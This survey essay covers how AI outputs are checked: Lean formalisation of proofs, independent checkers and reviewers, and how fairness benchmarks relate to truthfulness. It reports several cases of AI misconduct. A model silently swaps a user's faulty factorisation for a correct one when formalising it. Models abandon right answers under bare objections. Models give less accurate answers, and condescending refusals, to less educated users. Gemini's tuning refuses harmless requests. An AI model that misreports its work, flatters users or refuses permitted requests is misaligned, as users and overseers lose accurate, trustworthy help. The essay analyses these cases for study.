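Somebody still has to run the check. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, describes a request from Anthropic for an opinion on its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The blogger's computer ran out of memory, and the blogger would make no claim about the proof until it had compiled on a machine with 96 processor cores. A reviewer also has to check that the code doesn't use Lean's "sorry" keyword, which stands in for a missing proof, or add its own assumptions.

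Lean has had a bug that affected the soundness of its checks. But Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, thinks the main risk is that Lean verifies a different theorem from the one somebody intended.

### Whether the formal statement says what was meant

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a Lean version that looks right but is false, because it uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement but would reject any attempted proof.

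Other misstatements are more dangerous because they make a theorem easier to prove. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that a continuous function on a non-empty compact set, such as the numbers from 0 to 1, reaches a maximum. This means there is a point x where the function is at least as high as at every point y. If a translator puts "for every y" first, the statement becomes "for every y there is an x where the function is at least as high as at y". That is trivially true, since x can be y itself, so Lean would accept a proof of it.

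The code may also prove only part of what a paper covers. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Xena reports that for around 38 of 290 theorems with code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. For one paper on a conjecture open since 1960, the code proved a corollary instead. But three papers turned out to contain a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

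Checking the statement is usually much less work than checking the proof, but not always. To confirm that the company Axiom's Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups states the right theorem, a person would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to Xena, the best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, which is reasonable because many wrong definitions would have made the theorem false. For VP ≠ VNP, a reader has to confirm that the files define terms like the permanent and the size of a calculation as complexity theorists do.

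Even if the statement is right, Lean may have checked a different argument from the one in the paper. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0 instead of 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)², without mentioning the change. Lean accepted the resulting proof, which was valid, but the user's proof was still wrong.

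Bastounis and colleagues found subtler differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. One estimate in the paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result needs five and is therefore weaker. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that Lean shows the theorem to be correct. But they argue that readers who want to reuse the paper's intermediate results can't rely on Lean for them.

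They also argue that faithfully translating ambiguous mathematical text is, in general, harder than any problem a computer program can solve. That claim covers every possible text, so people and models can still translate a particular theorem correctly. Current models seem to do this well. When GPT-5.2 graded single-attempt translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, it accepted 83% of each model's translations. Zhang and colleagues then reviewed the 54 rejected translations and classified only 4 as real errors, so most of the rejections were GPT-5.2's mistakes.

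### Sensors and actions

An assay or a thermometer can reveal errors about the current state of a particular thing, which text alone can't establish. Finding a fault in the instrument itself requires a separate standard, as the jammed wind gauge shows, and the instrument can't help with anything it doesn't measure. A photograph of the sample wouldn't show how much lead is in it, and Reynolds expects images to help models recognise objects but not to replace calibrated measurement.

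Acting on a belief can also expose an error. A robot that breaks a glass while reaching for it gets immediate feedback about a specific movement. Feedback on a chatbot's medical advice may arrive weeks later, if at all, and the patient may have recovered or got worse for reasons unrelated to the advice. Success is weak evidence that a belief is true when a false belief would have led to the same action.

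Reynolds describes a coding agent from Anthropic in which a separate classifier examines each proposed action and blocks those it classifies as destructive or irreversible, so a second program can stop an action even when the agent has not detected a problem. However, the classifier checks for safety rather than truth, and Reynolds notes that nobody had measured whether giving it more information made its errors more independent of the agent's.

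### People as reviewers

Human reviewers can catch errors that no program checks for, provided they have the relevant evidence and the power to change the result. In Zhang and colleagues' study, reviewers judged 13 of the 67 rejected translations to be faithful after all. On a separate random sample, pairs of reviewers gave the same verdict in 76% to 91% of cases. Some disagreements were about what counts as faithful, such as whether a property already built into a Lean definition needs to be stated separately.

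A user who objects without giving evidence is a much weaker check, because the objection doesn't identify what is wrong. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) studied whether models respond to such objections by correcting wrong answers or abandoning right ones. The researchers trained a probe on questions that a model had first answered incorrectly, to distinguish answers the model kept from those it corrected. They then tested whether the probe could distinguish answers the model kept from those it abandoned on questions it had first answered correctly.

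When the researchers cut the replies short, the probe scored between 0.57 and 0.69 across three small models, where guessing scores 0.5. Correcting an error and caving in therefore seemed to share a tendency to change the answer. When two of the models could use up to 1,024 tokens per reply, the probe scored between 0.41 and 0.60 and no longer reliably improved predictions based on the model's initial confidence. Correcting and caving no longer looked like the same response once the models had room to reason.

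### Whether each route helps only where it is needed

Reynolds predicts that a check will help with tasks that need the information it provides and help little with others. Search should help answer a question about a medical guideline, while a measuring instrument should help answer a question about one patient's blood. Finding that search alone helped equally with both would count against the theory.

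The existing results partly fit this prediction. Repeated sampling reduced GPT-5's false answers without supplying facts it lacked. Lean's error messages helped a model write valid code, but the code often still had the wrong meaning. Newer models succeeded in a single attempt. This also fits, because the relevant mathematics is stable and widely published, so a newer model can learn in training what an older one needed tools for. But none of these experiments compared several checks across several kinds of task, as testing the prediction would require. Reynolds proposes such an experiment with medical questions but hasn't run it, and offers no measurements of how much sensors or actions improve a model's answers.

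Another, simpler explanation is that checks help by adding relevant information, which would explain equally well why a blood test helps with a question about blood. To distinguish the two explanations, Reynolds suggests comparing two checkers that have the same information and accuracy but differ in how often they make the same errors as the model.

Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions wrong. Two checkers answer the same questions, and each also gets 100 wrong. Each checker flags every answer that differs from its own. The first checker shares 60 of the model's errors, and the second shares 10.

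| Checker | Errors caught | Errors missed | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares 60 errors | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Shares 10 errors | 90 | 10 | 90 |

The more independent checker catches more than twice as many errors but also raises more false alarms, so Reynolds wants testers to count both.

A second judge from another company can still miss the same errors as the first. In Zhang and colleagues' study, Gemini accepted 98.7% of the translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted. An expert reviewed 72 of GPT-5.2's acceptances. Gemini had also accepted 70 of these, and the expert found three of the 70 unfaithful. Gemini had rejected only the other two, so it missed three errors in the sample and caught at most two.

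Copies of one model are likely to share even more blind spots. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's paper refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about the minimum time computers need to solve certain problems. According to the paper, other instances of the models that wrote the Lean proof reviewed it, and AI models compared it with the printed version. Lean independently checks the formal derivation, but there is no equally independent check that the Lean proof matches the printed version.

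## How fairness-based accounts define bias, and why truthfulness is a separate property

A proof checker or a chemical assay compares an output with something that can show it to be false. Tests for social bias more often compare two outputs from the same model. For example, a tester might ask for a reference letter for Kelly and another for Joseph, then look for differences. This comparison can reveal unfair treatment without showing whether the claims in either letter are true.

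### How "bias" came to mean social harm

*Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) uses "bias" in an older, neutral sense to mean any deviation from a standard, so the same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. At the time, women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists in the United States. Both figures are statistically biased relative to the population. Whether either is morally biased depends on what the distribution of jobs ought to be and on what keeps women or men out of the profession.

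In research on language technology, "bias" took on a narrower meaning. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, collected 146 papers on "bias" in systems that process language. They kept papers about social bias and discarded those about other kinds, such as slanted news coverage.

Even the remaining papers used the word "bias" in different ways. Researchers applied "racial bias" both to word vectors that placed names associated with African Americans close to unpleasant words and to toxicity detectors that rated tweets in African-American English as more offensive. About a third of the papers had no apparent ethical motivation, and many of those treated bias as a problem of system performance.

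Blodgett and colleagues sorted the papers by the harm they addressed. Allocational harm occurs when a system distributes things like jobs or credit unfairly, and representational harm occurs when it stereotypes a group, demeans it or fails to recognise that it exists. Thirty papers cited allocational harm as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

By 2023, surveys of the field used "bias" in its social sense by default. In *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2023) define social bias as unequal treatment or outcomes between social groups that result from historical and structural differences in power. *A Survey on Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) uses a narrower definition, under which a model is biased if it assumes a person has some characteristic because of their group. It also treats "fair" and "unbiased" as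 equivalent.

Suppose a company uses a model to help it hire aerospace engineers. Four different complaints could all take the form "the model is biased".

| Sense of "bias" | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Statistical deviation | Its estimates of the share of women in the profession average 4%, when the true figure is 7.8% |
| Departure from a moral or legal standard | It recommends fewer women than equally qualified men |
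| Stereotyped association | It writes "he" whenever it describes an imaginary engineer |
| Political slant | It favours one party's position on hiring quotas, however the user phrases the question |

Political slant need not involve a factual error, because it often concerns questions that have no factual answer. *From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study that used questionnaires designed to match voters with parties and found that ChatGPT's answers were closest to those of GroenLinks in the Netherlands and the Greens in Germany. Many such questions ask what a government should do, so a tester can measure the slant but can't mark the answers true or false.

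*Fuck the Algorithm* (2025) describes arguments about algorithmic bias as often bitter, with AI researchers and scholars of AI's social effects talking past one another. This happens easily when an engineer defends the accuracy of an estimate while a critic objects to who gets hired.

### How researchers measure fairness

Most measures of fairness between groups fit a formula that Gallegos and colleagues give:

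|M(G) − M(G′)| ≤ ε

G and G′ are two groups, M is the quantity the tester chooses to compare, and ε is the largest gap the tester will accept. The choice of M determines whether the tester needs to know any facts.

The simplest way to measure this kind of bias is to change the group named in a prompt and compare the outputs. Suppose a model recommends hiring 62 of 100 applicants with Dutch names, but only 55 when the tester gives the same applicants Turkish names. The tester can calculate this gap of 7 percentage points without knowing whether any of the applicants would be good at the job. The same method would find no gap in a model that gave every group the same false answer, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

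A second method compares error rates. Here M could be the share of questions the model answers correctly for each group, so the tester needs an answer key.

Testers can also compare how a model depicts different groups. *Fairness in Large Language Models* (Chu, Wang and Zhang, 2024) describes a study in which ChatGPT wrote recommendation letters for Kelly and Joseph. It portrayed Kelly as warm and amiable and Joseph as a natural leader and role model. The contrast suggests a stereotype whether or not the descriptions are accurate.

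Some comparisons of this kind use a model's word vectors instead of its text. The Word Embedding Association Test, which Chu and colleagues explain, calculates for each word w

association(w) = average cos(w, a) − average cos(w, b)

where a runs over words such as "brother", b runs over words such as "sister", and cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. If "pistol" has an average similarity of 0.40 with the male words and 0.25 with the female ones, its association is 0.15. The test then compares a group of words like "pistol" with a group like "dance". Nothing in the calculation depends on who actually owns pistols or dances.

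### Equal but wrong, accurate but unequal

Even when fairness researchers use accuracy as M, the formula measures only the gap in accuracy between groups. Suppose two groups each ask 100 factual questions, and two models each answer every question, so every wrong answer is a false statement.

| Model | Right for group 1 | Right for group 2 | Gap | False answers in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 70 | 0 | 60 |
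| B | 98 | 90 | 8 | 12 |

Model A passes the fairness test however small ε is, and Model B fails whenever ε is below 8 points. But Model B is more truthful for both groups. People in group 2 get 10 false answers from it, compared with 30 from Model A.

A developer could close Model B's gap by making it give group 1 eight more false answers, but this wouldn't help group 2. A third model might get 95 answers right for each group, and a fourth might get 60 right for group 1 and 50 for group 2. So a model can be equally or unequally accurate across groups, whether or not it is truthful overall.

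The two properties do constrain each other when accuracy is high. If two equally large groups have an average accuracy of a%, the gap between them can't exceed 2 × (100 − a) points, because neither group can score above 100%. The largest possible gap is 12 points at Model B's average of 94%, 2 points at 99%, and zero at 100%.

This limit is much weaker when one group is small. If a group asks only 1% of the questions, a model could be 99% accurate overall and still answer all of that group's questions incorrectly.

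### A true statistic about the wrong thing

A model can also treat someone unfairly by relying on a fact. Suppose a story mentions an aerospace engineer without stating the engineer's sex, and a reader asks a model whether the engineer is a man or a woman. If 7.8% of aerospace engineers are women and the rest are men, a model that always answers "a man" will be correct for about 922 of 1,000 randomly chosen engineers, and the 78 or so it gets wrong will all be women.

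The statistic is true, but it doesn't establish a particular engineer's sex. Answering "probably a man" would state the odds fairly, and answering "the story doesn't specify" would avoid guessing.

A well-known test called BBQ checks whether models guess when a question doesn't give enough information to answer it. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an example in which two people enter a lawyer's office, one with a new briefcase and the other in a wheelchair. The model is asked which of them couldn't understand the discussion. The correct answer, that there isn't enough information, is both fair and supported by the evidence.

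### Always answering "no difference"

A model can make the opposite mistake by denying differences that exist. In the United States, for example, the law on compulsory military service applies to men but not to women. If a model answers that the law applies equally to both, it treats men and women alike, but its answer is false.

To separate such cases, Wang and colleagues divide fairness benchmarks into three kinds:

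- **Descriptive** benchmarks ask about the world as it is. One question concerns a shop that bans its staff from wearing anything on their heads, and asks which item it may refuse to let a job applicant wear. The answer is a baseball cap but not a hijab, because American employers must reasonably accommodate religious practice.
- **Normative** benchmarks ask what people should do or value, such as whether two loan applicants who differ only in age should get the same decision.
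- **Correlation** benchmarks look for associations without specifying which of these they want. A tester might compare how a model completes "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as".

A truthfulness test needs descriptive questions, because on a normative question a model can disagree with the benchmark's values without getting a fact wrong. A correlation prompt doesn't specify whether the completion should match current employment figures or a world with equal opportunities, so there is no agreed answer to check the completion against.

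Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rewarded ignoring differences between groups. More than half were correlation benchmarks. None was a descriptive benchmark that required a model to recognise a real difference. The researchers suggest this is partly because it is easy to change the group in a prompt and check whether the output changes, even on a large scale.

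They built eight benchmarks of their own, four descriptive and four normative. In each one, the right answer to 1,000 questions is that the groups differ in some relevant way, and the right answer to another 1,000 is that they don't. On the first thousand, they calculate difference awareness, which they call DiffAware:

DiffAware = questions where the model picks the right group / all questions where the groups differ

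A system that always answers "no difference" scores 0 on this measure. It gets every question in the second thousand right and would look perfectly fair on benchmarks that test only for equal treatment. But on the descriptive benchmarks, it would give a false answer to every question in the first thousand.

Real models aren't that extreme, but Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in ten models from 2024. The two that did best on older fairness tests, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, scored between 0.95 and 1 on those tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models weren't better at recognising differences, and prompts to avoid bias could make models get facts about groups wrong. But half of the new benchmarks are normative, so a low score on one of those may show only that a model's answers don't match the researchers' values.

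### Models that testers scored on both

Samson and colleagues tested more than 30 models in Dutch to help the City of Amsterdam learn which were suitable for government work. They rated factuality from 1 to 5, using questions on general knowledge, science and common misconceptions. They also measured bias, with lower figures being better. For gender and country of origin, they used how much a model's hiring decisions differed between groups, and for age and disability, they used a Dutch version of BBQ.

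| Model | Factuality | Age | Gender | Disability | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fietje 2 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| EuroLLM 22B | 1 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3 32B | 4 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Fietje 2, a small model made for Dutch, and EuroLLM 22B share the lowest factuality rating, but Fietje 2 has very little measured bias, while EuroLLM 22B has one of the highest bias figures for disability. Across all the models, Samson and colleagues found that bias was largely independent of quality, although the better models tended to show slightly more bias.

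The zero gaps between groups may make some models look fairer than they are. A model that recommends every applicant, or rejects every applicant, has no gap even if it hasn't interpreted the applications correctly.

People in Amsterdam's city government also ranked the two properties differently. A panel of in-house experts rated inclusion as the most important value, closely followed by factuality. Among 429 users of the city's internal chatbot, quality and factuality came first by a large margin.

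Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models*, found a sharper contrast among eight image generators. DALL-E 3 had the highest score for truthfulness, at 44.8 out of 100, and the lowest for fairness, at 66.1. HunyuanDiT scored 30.8 for truthfulness and 91.5 for fairness. Results from eight older image models can't establish a general trade-off, but a buyer who chose by one score alone would have picked the worst or nearly the worst model on the other.

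### Where the two complaints coincide

Some outputs are both false and unfair. Chu and colleagues give the example of a training text that says "all programmers are male and all nurses are female". A model that repeats this is wrong about millions of people and reinforces a stereotype about both jobs. A truthfulness test and a fairness test could each catch it, and correcting the facts would remove much of the unfairness.

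Truthfulness and fairness also overlap when a model gives more false answers to some groups of users than to others. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3-8B multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a short biography of the supposed user. On TruthfulQA, all three models got fewer questions right for less educated users and for non-native speakers of English than they did without a biography. Accuracy fell most for users who were both.

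Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect that post-training is partly responsible. Raters who know little about a subject may reward answers that confirm their existing beliefs, which would train a model to give less accurate answers to people who seem uninformed.

Claude also refused to answer less educated non-native speakers almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. In one refusal, Claude wrote that the question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". A refusal like this doesn't make a model less truthful, but it is unfair if the model answers the same question for somebody else.

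These models are more than two years old. Language models wrote most of the biographies, which may have been caricatures. Few people introduce themselves to a chatbot this way, though an assistant with memory may build up a similar description of its user.

Later studies found differences with less elaborate cues. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, told Llama-3.3-70B only that the user was, for example, a teenager, a Hindu or unemployed. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA varied by up to 3.8 percentage points across 18 such identities. To summarise the variation, they used

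PB = average of |sᵢ − s̄|

where sᵢ is the accuracy for one identity and s̄ is the average over all of them. For Llama this came to about 0.9 points. On the same measure, Model A would score 0 and Model B would score 4, so a low PB is no evidence of accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues also trained truth probes on the model's activations, which were right 86 to 87% of the time whichever identity the prompt mentioned. This suggests that the identity affected the model's answer more than it affected the information in its activations, although a probe can pick up other things that correlate with truth. Deleting irrelevant personal details from questions cut PB on TruthfulQA by an average of 77% across three models.

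People also reveal things about themselves by how they write. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, added a new question to the end of each of 8,011 real conversations between people and chatbots. The questions covered medicine, law, government benefits, salaries and politically charged facts, and the right answer should have been the same for everyone. In some areas, Llama 3 and Qwen3 changed their responses to more than half the questions depending on whether the earlier conversation came from a Black or a white user, or from a woman or a man. On politically charged facts, the answers leaned more conservative for older users and more liberal for younger ones.

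Kearney and colleagues measured whether the answers were consistent, not whether they were correct. But if a yes-or-no question has the same right answer for everybody, a model that answers "yes" to one person and "no" to another must be wrong for one of them. Comparing outputs can expose an error without an answer key, though it can't identify who received the wrong answer. It also misses errors the model makes for everyone. For medicine and law, the researchers chose questions on which the models were most uncertain, so the share of changed answers would probably be lower in ordinary use.

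Other inequalities have less to do with truth. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that AI agents succeeded at fewer tasks for speakers of African American English than for speakers of Standard American English. The difference was nearly 12 percentage points among people aged 35 to 54 and 19 points among those 55 and over. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (*Lost in Translation*, 2026) found that 34 models gave worse help with writing when the request was in less fluent English. A badly organised cover letter can put an applicant at a disadvantage even if everything in it is true.

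### Who decides what counts as a fact

Comparing accuracy between groups requires an answer key that someone has to write. One objection to treating truthfulness and fairness as separate properties is that powerful groups have more influence over which questions people ask, which sources count as reliable and which words are acceptable. A truthfulness test built on their sources would then measure how closely a model agrees with them.

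Good evidence supports the first part of this argument. Blodgett and colleagues describe struggles over "the right to decide what words will mean", such as white speakers' insistence on place names that Indigenous people found offensive. They also mention an experiment in which people labelling tweets were less likely to mark African-American English as offensive if they had been told about dialect differences. A toxicity detector trained on labels from people who had not been told would have scored well by repeating their misunderstanding.

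Power and wealth also affect what training data is available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that most training data comes from Western sources, and cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia. A test with only the American questions would make these models look much more knowledgeable than an Ethiopian user would find them.

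The reply is that this shows an answer key can be incomplete or wrong, but not that truth depends on power. To show that a key is wrong about Ethiopia, a critic has to compare it with how people in Ethiopia live. Blodgett and colleagues point out that descriptions of non-white people's languages as deficient helped to justify colonialism. Those descriptions were false even though powerful people supported them. If truth were whatever powerful people accepted, critics could have called the descriptions harmful but not false.

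Danks and London also say that anyone who alleges bias should specify the standard they are using. "This test is biased against Ethiopians" could mean that it has too few questions about Ethiopia, that its answers about Ethiopia are false, or that it uses a place name that the residents reject. A tester can fix the first problem by adding questions and the second by correcting the answer key, but the third can remain even when every answer is true.

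The reply is weaker when people have to decide what a category includes. Gallegos and colleagues note that social groups often have contested boundaries, and that labelling a group can strengthen those boundaries. For example, the size of an ethnic group depends on who counts as a member. A question that states a definition can have a correct answer, but the count can't determine which definition to use.

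If a colonial administration kept the only written records of a land dispute, a tester may also have no independent evidence to check the administration's version against. The answer key should then rate "the surviving records come from one side" above a confident yes or no.

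## Where truthfulness and fairness conflict

In early February 2024, Google added an image generator to its Gemini app. Some users who asked for historical scenes got images of Black Vikings or people of colour in Nazi-era uniforms, and within three weeks Google stopped the app from producing any images of people.

Google had caused these errors by trying to be fair. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) wrote that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world, and someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may not want people of only one ethnicity. But the tuning also affected requests for which a range made no sense, and over time the feature became so cautious that it refused harmless requests. Raghavan accepted that anyone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog",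 or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what they asked for.

Google could vary the people in pictures of an unnamed dog walker without making anything false, because such a picture doesn't imply anything about who walks dogs. The same adjustment to pictures of German soldiers in 1943 gave viewers a false idea of what those soldiers looked like. Raghavan's post also mentions hallucinations as a known problem with all language models, but these images had a different cause. The model probably had information about what Vikings looked like, but Google's tuning overrode it.

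### Why accurate answers can't be evenly spread

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins*, cite the Gemini images as a reason to test accuracy and fairness separately. Their benchmark, Fact-or-Fair, starts from 19 American statistics, such as employment, crime and life expectancy. Some questions are about the statistics themselves, such as which of four racial groups has the highest crime rate. Others are about individuals. For example, a supermarket security guard has to decide which of four people is least likely to have been involved in a recent shoplifting incident, knowing only their names, ages, genders and races. None of those details is evidence about the theft, so the researchers want a model to spread its choices evenly.

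They measure evenness with an entropy score. For a question with k possible groups, it is

S = −(1/log k) × Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the model's answers that name group i. The score is 1 if the model names every group equally often and 0 if it always names the same one.

Now suppose the question has a right answer, and the model gives it with probability a. The answers are then as even as they can be if the model divides the remaining 1 − a equally among the k − 1 wrong groups. This gives an upper bound on the score:

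maximum S = [−a log a − (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(k − 1))] / log k

With two groups and an accuracy of 0.9, the wrong group gets 0.1 of the answers. In base-2 logarithms, the two terms are 0.137 and 0.332. Their sum is divided by log 2, which is 1, so the score can't exceed 0.47. With four groups and an accuracy of 0.75, the score is highest when the errors are split evenly, so that each of the three wrong groups gets one answer in twelve. The correct group's term is then 0.311 and the wrong groups' terms total 0.896. Dividing their sum by log 4, which is 2, gives a maximum of 0.60. A model that is always right must score 0, even though one that guesses blindly can reach 1.

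Averaging over many questions doesn't avoid the bound, because the formula describes a concave curve. A model that was perfectly accurate on half the questions and perfectly even on the other half would score lower on average than one with the same intermediate accuracy on every question.

The result shows little more than that a model which usually gives the right answer usually gives the same answer, so it doesn't prove that a developer has to choose between truth and fairness. It also concerns accuracy and evenness on the same questions, where nobody needs both. A model that named men and women equally often when asked who lives longer would be wrong half the time without being fairer to anyone. Huang and colleagues want accuracy on questions about statistics and evenness on questions about individuals, and the bound allows a model to have both.

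The table shows GPT-4o's results out of 100. For the questions about individuals, "expected group" means the group the statistic points to, so a high figure there is a sign of stereotyping.

| Questions about | Picks expected group (gender) | Picks expected group (race) | Fairness (gender) | Fairness (race) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 96 | 55 | 3 | 4 |
| Individuals | 54 | 30 | 99.8 | 99 |
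| Individuals, after reading the statistics | 64 | 47 | 94 | 89 |

Overall, GPT-4o scored 75 for accuracy on statistics and 97 for fairness towards individuals. Its weak point was knowledge of racial statistics, and making it less fair to individuals wouldn't have improved that knowledge. Huang and colleagues suggest that the low score may be partly due to organisations defining racial groups differently.

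The fairness figures need careful reading because they combine the entropy score with a second measure, which compares a model's answers to the "highest" and "lowest" versions of each question. A model that always answered "male" would have an entropy score of 0 but a combined fairness score of 1, because its answers to the two versions would match perfectly.

Entropy also changes little when answers are close to even. After reading which groups had the highest and lowest rates, GPT-4o chose someone of the highest-rate gender 66% of the time when asked about the highest, where chance would give 50%. For race, it chose someone from the highest-rate group 50% of the time, where chance would give 25%. A two-to-one split between two groups still has an entropy score of about 0.92, so a model can score above 0.9 and still have a clear tendency to judge individuals by their group.

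Random choice is an odd ideal, because a guard who accuses shoppers at random is still making unfounded accusations, even if they are spread evenly. If the model could answer that the descriptions don't indicate who stole anything, as it can in the BBQ test, it would be both truthful and fair.

Fact-or-Fair covers only the United States, two genders and four racial groups, and the six language models it tests all date from 2024 or earlier. The researchers also tested four image generators by asking for portraits of a person "representing" the highest or lowest rate of, for example, unemployment. The best generator, DALL-E 3, matched the statistics only 44% of the time, compared with about 37% for guessing. This is weak evidence about what the generators know, since it isn't clear what such a portrait should look like.

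### Instructions to be unbiased

Measures meant to make a model fairer can substantially reduce its accuracy on factual questions. Wang and colleagues tested this with their eight benchmarks, which total 16,000 questions. They first ran ten models without special instructions, then tested three of the larger ones with four "debiasing" prompts from earlier research. One prompt tells the model to give an unbiased answer that doesn't rely on stereotypes, and another tells it that taking any protected characteristic into account is illegal.

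In nearly every case, the models then identified fewer of the real differences between groups. The effect was much larger on questions about values, but the prompts also made models change correct factual answers to wrong ones. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation answered, when given the prompt, that neither women nor men were.

The exception was a set of questions about which of two religious groups could more reasonably claim asylum in the United States because of persecution in a particular country. Wang and colleagues suspect that a model told to be less biased favored answers that granted asylum to one group over answers that denied it to both.

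A second measure helps to explain why developers might not notice the damage. Wang and colleagues call it contextual awareness, or CtxtAware:

CtxtAware = A / (A + F)

A is the number of questions on which the groups differ and the model picks the right group. F is the number on which they don't differ but the model picks one anyway. Suppose A is 700 and F is 300, out of 1,000 questions of each type. The model recognises 70% of the real differences, and its CtxtAware, A/(A + F), is also 0.7. If a prompt makes the model less likely to distinguish between groups, A might fall to 400 and F to 50. CtxtAware rises to 0.89, but the model now misses 60% of the real differences. A test that counted only unjustified distinctions would show a clear improvement.

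Models prompted to notice differences between groups identified more of the real ones, but also treated groups differently where they shouldn't have. More capable models had better CtxtAware scores, and current models may be better than these older ones at recognizing when an instruction about bias is relevant.

Wang and colleagues suggest retrieving documents for the factual questions, which would at least give the model evidence to weigh against the instruction. When a request leaves something unspecified, a system can give more than one answer. The Turkish sentence "o bir doktor" doesn't specify the doctor's gender, and Google's translation service has offered both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor". Choosing "he" because most doctors in the training text were men would add a claim the speaker didn't make.

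### Whether a well-supported belief can wrong someone

Reporting that women are overrepresented in an occupation doesn't wrong anybody. Philosophers disagree about whether it can be wrong to use such a statistic to form a belief about one person.

In 1995, the historian John Hope Franklin hosted a dinner at a Washington club to celebrate the Presidential Medal of Freedom he was about to receive. A white woman mistook him for a member of staff and told him to fetch her coat. The philosopher Tamar Gendler discussed the incident in 2011 as an example of how background knowledge about race can shape what people think. If 95% of the Black men in the building that evening had worked there, the woman's belief would have had statistical evidence behind it, but most people would still think she wronged Franklin.

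Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder argue that a belief can wrong someone even if the believer never acts on it, because we care about what other people think of us as well as how they treat us. Morality and rationality then seem to conflict, since the evidence supports a belief that morality forbids.

Defenders of moral encroachment try to remove the conflict by arguing that how much evidence a belief needs depends partly on what is morally at stake if it is wrong. Being 95% sure may be enough to believe that a parcel has arrived, but not enough to believe that a particular Black man is a waiter. They conclude that the woman's belief was unjustified.

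Moral encroachment resembles the scoring rule under which a model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L), where L is the penalty for an error. It applies something like this penalty to believing as well as speaking. By Danks and London's figures, about 92.2% of American aerospace engineers are men. Under the scoring rule, someone with only that figure should guess that a given engineer is a man if the penalty is 9, which sets the threshold at 90%, but not if the penalty is 19, which sets it at 95%.

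Critics such as Georgi Gardiner answer that evidence doesn't become weaker because a belief might hurt someone. If the woman's belief was faulty, there should be an ordinary explanation. One possibility is that statistics alone don't justify an outright belief about an individual, however high the percentage. Few people think you can know before the draw that your lottery ticket will lose, although the odds of losing are far higher than 95%. On this account, the woman was entitled to think Franklin probably worked there, but she wronged him by treating this as settled and giving him an order.

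For many model outputs, the dispute over whether beliefs themselves can wrong people, or only their use can, makes no practical difference. When a story doesn't specify an engineer's gender, both sides can object if a model says the engineer is a man. The dispute matters more when a system makes a prediction about somebody and never shows it. Suppose a company's software estimates from an applicant's postcode that he is likely to leave within a year, but no one uses the estimate. If beliefs can wrong people, and the software's internal state is enough like a belief, he might already have a complaint. If only the use of a prediction can wrong him, he has no complaint until the estimate affects a decision. The evidence that models have beliefs in the full sense is too uncertain to give the first possibility much support.

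### Political lean in models trained on facts

Treating political sides alike is another form of fairness, and it can also conflict with accuracy. In 2024 Suyash Fulay and colleagues tested whether training for truthfulness gives a model a political lean. They trained reward models, the networks that score answers during post-training, to prefer true statements to false ones, using TruthfulQA and other collections of facts. They then used these models to score pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same subject. In one pair, the left-leaning statement was that the government should heavily subsidise health care, and the right-leaning one was that private markets are the best way to keep it affordable.

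The reward models tended to score the left-leaning statements higher. This lean was strongest on subjects such as climate, energy and labour unions, and weak or reversed on taxes and the death penalty. Existing reward models trained on ordinary human preferences also favoured left-leaning statements.

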